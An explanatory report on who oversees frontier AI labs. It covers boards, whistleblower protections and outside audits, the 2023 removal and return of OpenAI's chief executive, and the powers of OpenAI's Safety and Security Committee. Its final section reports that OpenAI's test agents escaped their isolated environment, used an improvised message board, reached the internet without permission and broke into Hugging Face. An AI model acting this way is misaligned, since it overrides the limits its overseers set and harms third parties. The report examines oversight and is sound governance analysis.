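# Board control, staff whistleblowing and outside audit access at frontier AI labs

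## What are boards, whistleblowers and outside auditors meant to do at an AI lab?

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable. Laws define these companies by the computing power used in training, and sometimes also by revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. These companies test the safety of their own models, and their executives decide when a model is safe enough to release.

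Other people can check executives' decisions. Directors can overrule or replace the executives. Employees can report a danger to someone higher up or outside the company. Outside evaluators, auditors and government inspectors can examine the models and records directly. All of these checks are meant to get information from the people who have it to someone who can act on it.

### Who knows what inside a lab

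The engineers who run the tests see the results first, along with incidents that may never appear in a published document. Executives mostly work from summaries. Directors typically meet only a few times a year and work from what the executives give them. Regulators and the public have even less direct access to the information.

Most of the large labs have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues noted in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Few people can tell whether a company follows its framework. Homewood and colleagues point out that even senior managers, directors and staff on other projects depend on the few people who apply it for that information. A board can therefore be badly misinformed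 without anyone lying to it, for example if a test result loses a caveat each time someone passes it up.

The gap is widest for internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but a model that only employees use gets none of this outside scrutiny. An internal model may also carry more risk than the public version, since labs often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them write experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, acknowledges throughout that its authors lacked information on how labs use models internally.

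Some current and former lab employees made the same complaint in the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the text that Quartz printed, they wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information and have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that they did not believe bespoke corporate governance structures were enough to change this.

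### A failed test, one week before release

In a hypothetical case, a lab is a week from releasing a model when a safety tester finds that, with a little extra prompting, it gives a would-be attacker usable help with a biological weapon. Under the lab's safety framework, such a result calls for stronger safeguards before release, and those would take two months to build. The head of product thinks the test was poor. The chief executive agrees and keeps the release date, and perhaps fifteen people know what happened.

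The board of directors has formal authority over the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day, and can appoint or dismiss that person. The directors can order a delay if they learn about failed tests, either because the lab's rules require those results to go straight to a board committee or because the head of safety may approach directors without the chief executive's permission. If information reaches the board only through the chief executive, the directors will probably hear that testing went well overall.

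Directors' willingness to use their authority depends on who chose them. Shareholders ordinarily elect the board, and some companies issue shares that carry many votes each. A founder with enough of these shares can choose the directors while owning a minority of the company, and those directors are unlikely to dismiss the founder. The company's legal form also matters. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. They can cite that purpose when voting to postpone a lucrative release, but it doesn't help them get the relevant test results.

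The tester may take the matter beyond her superiors. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger, whether inside the organisation, to an authority or in public. The tester could write to a director, contact a government office or call a journalist, and she could lose her job for any of these. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that whistleblower laws exist to stop such retaliation against people who use the proper channels. If a company punishes an employee for reporting, she can typically sue or complain to an agency to seek compensation or her job back. A similar example in the paper shows that the tester might not be protected, because some whistleblower statutes cover only reports of lawbreaking, and a lab that releases a dangerous model may have broken no law.

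An outside evaluator with access before release might find the same weakness without anyone inside the lab having to take a risk, but only if the lab provides the right version of the model and enough time to test it. An auditor would instead ask for the test log and the record of the release decision and compare both with the framework. A government inspector could demand the same papers by law and, where a statute allows it, stop the release.

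An annual audit would probably come months too late for this model. It could still affect the decision, because a chief executive who expects an auditor to read the file may think harder before overriding a failed test. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. It is unknown whether this effect would hold at an AI lab facing a commercial deadline.

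### Evaluation, audit and inspection

At the labs, "evaluation" usually means a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses models or the organisations that run them. It reserves "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination of a company's activities, records and claims by a qualified party, and calls for frontier audits to be based on deep access to non-public information. It also proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit can give.

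In the invented case, evaluators coax the model into giving dangerous answers, while auditors find out that the lab knew about those answers and shipped the model anyway. A lab can have plenty of evaluation without any auditing, and the model's test scores don't show how the executives responded to them.

Auditors can also check the wrong thing. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. The Monday release fails on compliance. But if the lab had written its threshold so loosely that the tester's result didn't count as a warning, a compliance reviewer would correctly pass the release even though the model was just as dangerous.

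Regulatory inspectors work for a public authority, and the law doesn't let a company choose its inspector or refuse a visit. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. They argue that AI regulation, by contrast, has mostly required little disclosure until a system reaches outside users. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's, would be a constant presence somewhat like these inspectors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a version in which the companies themselves would commit to granting that access, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

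### Four tests for a check

A check can exist on paper and still not work. To be effective, it needs the relevant information, independence from the people it checks, the power to act, and a way to make its findings known.

Access and independence recur in the literature on outside scrutiny. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, list both among six requirements, along with a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, resources and expertise. Brundage and colleagues include both among their eight design principles, along with clear communication of results. They take access to include training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, as well as the finished model.

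Independence is hard to secure. An Illinois act tries to require it of auditors. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, and Homewood and colleagues warn that an auditor's wish to keep large clients can produce overly positive reviews. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive and employees whose savings are in company shares have similar conflicts of interest.

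Both lists of requirements concern scrutiny, and neither includes the power to stop anything. A lab could meet every requirement, receive a damning report and still release the model days later. Homewood and colleagues do consider what should happen after a bad finding. Their minimalist option delays nothing, and even their comprehensive one delays only certain actions until the company complies in key areas. Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that governments should have the power to block or deter a model's deployment where third-party assessment points to unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that could accelerate those dangers. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism in the use of that power.

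The effect of an audit's findings depends largely on who hears them. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish redacted reports while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full text. That division seems sensible, provided that someone who receives the full text will act on it. In the invented case, the chief executive already knows about the problem, so a confidential report to him alone changes nothing, but one to the directors might. Publicity matters most when everyone with authority knows about a problem and has chosen not to act.

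These checks have very different weaknesses. The board has authority but gets its information second-hand. An employee who tests models has first-hand information, but she has no authority and is paid by the people she would be accusing. An outside evaluator can be independent of the lab and still see only what the lab chooses to show.

Boards, whistleblowers and auditors also depend on one another more than the separate debates about them suggest. Auditors learn a lot from interviews. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they had kept from upper management. But those employees may also stay quiet because they fear retaliation or benefit when the model ships. Weak whistleblower protection therefore makes audits less effective too.

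### The case for outside scrutiny, and for limits on it

The main argument for these checks is that a company has the wrong incentives to grade its own work. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, observe that the firms racing to build the most powerful models also evaluate the models' safety, decide which failures matter and choose what to tell the public. They point out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly, and that public companies do not certify their own accounts. They go too far in claiming that the public knows of recent hacking by AI models only because the labs disclosed it, since by their own account the security team at one of the companies under attack had noticed the intrusion itself. Their argument is stronger for an event like the failed test, which has no victim to notice it.

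Brundage and colleagues write that the conflict of interest puts safety teams under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. They also argue that careless developers can spend less on safety and still make the same public claims as careful ones, and that customers cannot tell the two apart until someone independent has checked their claims.

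These advocates form a fairly small circle. Miles Brundage co-founded the institute AVERI to promote frontier AI auditing. According to his *The Launch of AVERI*, Hadfield advises the institute, and Fathom, which Freedman heads, helps to fund it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that assess AI models. These ties are a reason for more caution about the advocates' confidence that good audits are achievable soon, but they don't refute the argument about incentives, which readers can check for themselves.

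One argument for limiting whistleblower protections is that some secrets deserve protection. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a law covering every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring away one employee with access. It could also protect people who publish details that help bad actors reproduce a dangerous capability. If the tester had posted the exact prompts that broke the model, she would have helped attackers as well as warning the public. These risks are a good reason to control who receives a report, but they don't justify barring everyone from receiving one.

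Auditors create a security risk because they learn where a company's defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The count is not specific to auditors, so it gives little idea of how often auditors leak information. Homewood and colleagues think familiar precautions, such as supervised document rooms and logs of every file a reviewer opens, can reduce the risk.

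Outside review also takes time and money. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objects in its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) that each dollar a developer spends on compliance is a dollar less for AI capabilities and safety research. The letter doesn't estimate what an audit would cost. How quickly AI systems change seems to be the more serious difficulty. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, accept that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

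The hardest objection concerns competence. CCIA, another technology trade association, asks in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how anyone would enforce those standards and whether a state would need to license the auditors. These are fair questions. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI. They rate specialist evaluation firms the opposite way, so they favour pairing the two. Brundage and colleagues themselves write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist.

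The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests, but they disagree about what should come first. CCIA wants states to study whether an auditing system is feasible before they require audits. Freedman and Hadfield expect that a legal framework for independent verification would create the market and attract the engineers and auditors who are now missing. Amodei has moved from the first position towards the second. He defends his company's earlier preference for rules that required only disclosure by saying that regulators often lack the information to decide well, but he now thinks the risks are definite enough to justify mandatory testing. The shortage of auditors is a strong argument against an early deadline but a weaker one against setting any deadline. It doesn't affect whether a lab's directors should hear about a failed test, or whether the person who ran the test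 should be able to tell them safely.

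## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, but within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. Much of the evidence about why the dismissal didn't last came out only in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, took OpenAI to trial over its turn away from its nonprofit origins. The jury rejected his suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but by then most of the people involved in the dismissal had testified.

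### The board and what it knew

Six people sat on the board. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

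OpenAI's board was legally the board of a charity, which controlled the for-profit business that sold the products and took Microsoft's investment. Four of the six directors could therefore replace the chief executive without asking any shareholder. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the charity the "overall governing body" for all the company's activities and noted that the independent directors held no equity.

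The board had the power to act and some independence, but it was poorly informed. Toner gave her fullest account on a podcast in May 2024, summarised in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board ‘Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch’*. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. As a result, she said, the board could hardly know how well those processes worked.

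One alleged instance comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker*. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner, a director, reportedly asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

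In 2023 the directors began to hear more because senior staff bypassed Altman. Toner testified that the decision to remove him started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, and that the directors saw "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had discussed it with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document describing what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

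In recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026).

Altman and Toner had also quarrelled over a research paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which argued that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to hurry out their own products, possibly at the expense of safeguards. Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing* reports that Altman said the paper had harmed the company and then sought support for removing her. The Decoder reports an allegation that he met directors one at a time and played their statements off against each other. The directors saw this as further evidence that they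 couldn't trust him. The quarrel also gave Toner a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to seek support for her account from people who had no quarrel with Altman.

### Five days in November

The four directors met without Brockman and voted to remove Altman. OpenAI then announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but asked him to stay on as president. He quit the same day. Brockman said Murati was the only member of management who knew beforehand (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025).

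Altman went home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to the *New Yorker* article that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. He told the magazine that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). By Saturday, news outlets were reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and staff, wanted both men back.

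The directors pressed Altman on a call to admit to a pattern of deception. He replied that he couldn't change his personality, according to people on the call who spoke to *The New Yorker*. The remaining directors also met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the idea.

The directors had just praised Murati as exceptionally qualified, but she used her time in charge to push for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a DeepLearning.AI account of the week. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them.

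Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. The new board kept D'Angelo and added Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, as chair and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back without board seats, though Altman later regained his. Altman also agreed to an internal investigation (Meyer, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, 2023). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

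### How the board lost its leverage

Neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote on the board. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could legally have refused to resign, but the company would then have lost almost all its employees.

Nearly 670 of 700 employees, or about 96 per cent, signed the staff letter, according to Fan and Nguyen. Later accounts give a figure of more than 700, probably because signing continued. The signatories said they would resign and might join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and stepped down themselves. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Taylor as one of them, so the employees had a hand in choosing the chairman of the board that would oversee their company.

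A threat of mass resignation is usually weak because hundreds of people can't all find comparable work in a week, but the signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he had a backup plan almost immediately, and Microsoft reportedly finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar.

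Microsoft had strong reasons to move fast. It had invested about $13 billion, and Nadella testified to a "massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Courthouse News reported that he feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk. The job offer therefore protected Microsoft whichever way the dispute ended, and it also made Altman's side much stronger. In messages from the same days, Microsoft executives and Altman discussed possible new directors, and Microsoft's chief technology officer gave one candidate a "strong, strong no", as GeekWire found in an unredacted court exhibit.

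Employees also had money at stake. Many held equity, and when the board acted, a sale was pending that would have let them turn some of it into cash. If the company had collapsed, the sale would have been very unlikely to go through on the same terms. It is hard to tell how much this influenced the employees who signed the letter. They wrote about the mission and accused the directors of incompetence, and they may have sincerely believed what they wrote while also wanting the money.

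The directors gave the staff very little reason to side with them. Their public case rested on the statement about candour, and they gave no examples. Nadella, who learned of the dismissal at the last minute, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them either, and called the episode "amateur city". Toner still declined to give details in an interview that December. But she said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she regarded as an intimidation tactic, as Robison reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023).

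The board may have stayed silent partly for fear of exposing the colleagues who had supplied its evidence, who still worked for Altman or might do so again. Its silence left it dependent on two insiders, who soon withdrew their support. Murati had told the directors what she was seeing, but as interim chief executive she worked to bring Altman back, and Fan and Nguyen's citation of the staff letter lists her name first. Sutskever expressed regret for his part and voted for the reinstatement. An employee who was not part of the board's discussions would reasonably have concluded that the case against Altman was weak.

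### Was it about safety?

In response to Toner's podcast account, Taylor cited an independent review of the dismissal by the law firm WilmerHale, carried out for the new board. He said the review found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. He also said that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return.

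These claims can both be true. Toner complained that Altman had misled the directors, including about safety processes. She didn't claim that they had dismissed him to stop a dangerous product. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, points out that OpenAI's own web page about the review refers to a "breakdown in trust", which fits her version. The directors may have stopped believing what Altman told them about models in general, even if no particular model prompted the vote. For a board whose purpose was safety, that alone would be serious. The staff's support for Altman shows that the dismissal was unpopular, but has little bearing on whether he had been honest with his directors.

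Outsiders can't check the review because WilmerHale released no written report. Six people involved told *The New Yorker* that the investigation appeared designed to limit transparency, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Marcus notes that Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, worked closely with the firm. The findings may still be right, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them, and OpenAI has an interest in closing the matter.

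Altman disputes the charge. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", and he criticised how the directors had handled his removal (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called the events an "incredible betrayal" (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all accused him under oath of lying to or misleading them, Altman said he wasn't aware of their testimony but didn't agree with it.

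Some of those witnesses have interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and so does Musk, whose lawyers chose which witnesses to press. Sutskever founded a competitor too, but he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose by damaging it. The directors probably had real grounds for distrust, since four people with different positions and incentives gave broadly the same description, and two of them had helped Altman return. The verdict doesn't settle whether the directors' distrust was justified, because the suit concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and not the merits of the dismissal.

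### Three lessons people draw

Some conclude that a nonprofit cannot control a company that needs billions of dollars from investors. Fan and Nguyen blame much of the friction at OpenAI on the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit business, and propose that the law instead require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. The criticism of OpenAI's structure has some merit. In an ordinary start-up, the main investors have seats on the board, so the other directors learn before a vote whether those investors will oppose them. OpenAI's structure kept Microsoft off the board, and the directors learned its position afterwards, in public. But a safety committee would have been no better able to withstand a staff walkout. McCauley described a different weakness in the structure, which was meant to resist pressure from investors but relied on the company's leaders to keep the board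 informed.

A second view, supported by strong evidence, is that the structure was sound enough and these directors used it badly. They chose an interim chief executive without securing her support, surprised their largest investor, gave no examples, and went through three chief executives in five days. Sutskever testified that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a nonprofit board may properly discharge a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, but even then the directors had to persuade other people to work under the decision.

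Toner has said the board needed surprise because Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine it if he had known about the vote beforehand. That is plausible, given his reported campaign against her a month earlier, but it does much less to explain the board's silence afterwards. She also said that employees backed Altman because they were told the only alternative was the company's destruction. If so, a credible plan and a fuller explanation on the first evening might have kept some of them from siding with him.

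By Monday, OpenAI's staff and investors could leave together, and the directors had authority over a company whose employees had somewhere else to go. The threat to leave required a popular chief executive, a rich partner in Microsoft that depended on the same staff, and employees who had heard only one side. Not every board would face those conditions, and OpenAI's directors might have held out if the workforce had been divided or Microsoft had stayed neutral.

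Toner told The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy, and argued for different structures that involve more people. To do better than hers, a board would need a successor, an explanation and some understanding with its main investor before it voted. Arranging each of these means telling more people in advance, and any of them could warn the chief executive.

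## Who can overrule OpenAI's management now?

Two groups have formal power to overrule OpenAI's executives: the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, and that board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop the release of a model. Their powers rest largely on a restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, nearly two years after the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, and on conditions that two state attorneys general attached to the restructuring.

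### Shares and seats

The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. At closing, the Foundation held 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

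Microsoft received a slightly larger stake in the restructuring than the OpenAI Foundation, the charity, but it can't appoint directors. The Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group for as long as the Foundation keeps its special Class N shares. The board can also remove those directors, though others may be able to as well. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, gives the board the "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, describes the right to fire as non-exclusive. Even if other shareholders can vote a director out, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

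OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, rewrite its governance guidelines or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry the right to vote on directors.

These are strong rights, but most of the people who hold them also sit on the company's board. In mid-2026 the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards; Altman; Adam D'Angelo, the only other director from the 2023 board; Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; and Adebayo Ogunlesi. All except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance".

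In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the Group. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board in September. If nobody has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the Group's board. If the Group's board made a mistake, the Foundation directors who would have to overrule it would mostly be the same people.

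The Foundation's directors could still remove a chief executive, by acting as directors of the Group or by appointing a Group board that would. But the restructuring doesn't stop employees from threatening to resign together, or a rich partner from offering to hire them, as happened in 2023.

### What the attorneys general required

The states had a say because OpenAI began as a charity. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity". OpenAI first proposed a plan that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own, and OpenAI changed the plan under pressure from both. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI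 recapitalization* (2025) lists what Jennings obtained in return for not objecting. The California memorandum covers most of the same terms in more detail.

The most unusual condition limits what OpenAI Group's directors may consider on safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance competing interests, but on these issues OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or anything else, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The same rule applies to the SSC's decisions. For example, a director deciding whether to hold back a model after a failed safety test may not consider the lost revenue or the effect on the next share sale.

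The rule against considering profit in safety and security decisions still leaves directors some discretion. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful competitor develop it first. That argument often leads to the same decision as an argument about profit. The rule also applies only once someone has classed a decision as a matter of safety or security. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of those words, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover a launch date or a training schedule.

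California can monitor the agreement in several ways. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in the rights of its Class N shares. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court before the change takes effect, but it doesn't give the power to veto the change.

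The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so an outsider who thinks OpenAI has broken a promise will probably have to persuade an attorney general to act. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign to block the restructuring, still called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt a deployment "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

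### From advisory panel to veto

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 with little independence. Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman led it, so the chief executive helped oversee his own decisions. It could only make recommendations to the board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes (ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*). Kolter joined in August and became chair in September, when Altman left. The other members were then D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The Decoder reported that senior management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release.

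The attorneys general made this arrangement a commitment to the states and specified the committee's powers. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must show that contract to the California attorney general but hasn't made it public.

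Kolter cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he has the right to observe all meetings of its board and committees. He also has the right to receive whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. This partly addresses the poor information that hampered the 2023 board. But if executives withhold information from the Group's directors, Kolter won't get it either.

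OpenAI's management still makes the first decision on safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions. A bad decision stands unless the SSC notices it and steps in.

Christiano's appointment gave it a second member who could judge the technical evidence first-hand. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI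 and from all model evaluations. The recusal keeps him from testing OpenAI's or its competitors' models for the government while he helps oversee OpenAI, but it also deprives the government of an experienced evaluator.

Christiano's appointment seems to meet a requirement set by the attorneys general. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the Group's board, and Christiano will be only a non-voting observer there. California used slightly different wording, requiring "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter ("NFP" being the nonprofit). A strict reader could take that to mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. But the purpose was presumably to add Foundation directors who don't also answer for the company's profits, and his appointment does that. If the committee's other members haven't changed, three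 of the five still sit on both boards.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related server failure in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, and the tests resumed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required".

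On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced a review with external advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026). But Not For Private Gain pointed out in early September that the public still didn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had played any role in the decisions that led to the attack.

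This put the committee in an awkward position, since a thorough review would have to examine what the committee itself had known. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated how the agents had behaved, but findings about the agents' behaviour don't establish what directors heard or when.

The committee's best-known power, halting a release, also didn't apply to the attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's remit includes the safety of model development, so it could presumably have demanded tighter controls on testing. But it would have needed the kind of information that hadn't even reached the leaders handling the July server failure. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting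 it. Its August summary of those changes doesn't give the committee a role.

### Who decided on the pauses and releases?

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had held a model back on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than receive briefings, but his account leaves out the models and the dates. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

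OpenAI presented the decisions that followed the Hugging Face attack as its own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that many research projects involving Astra, a forthcoming model, were also waiting for tougher security. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

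On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first of its models to cross its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Neither the 1 September statement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, mentions the SSC, and the August announcement of the pauses doesn't mention it either.

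Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that OpenAI also temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models around the same time. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company a fair amount of credit for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one making it.

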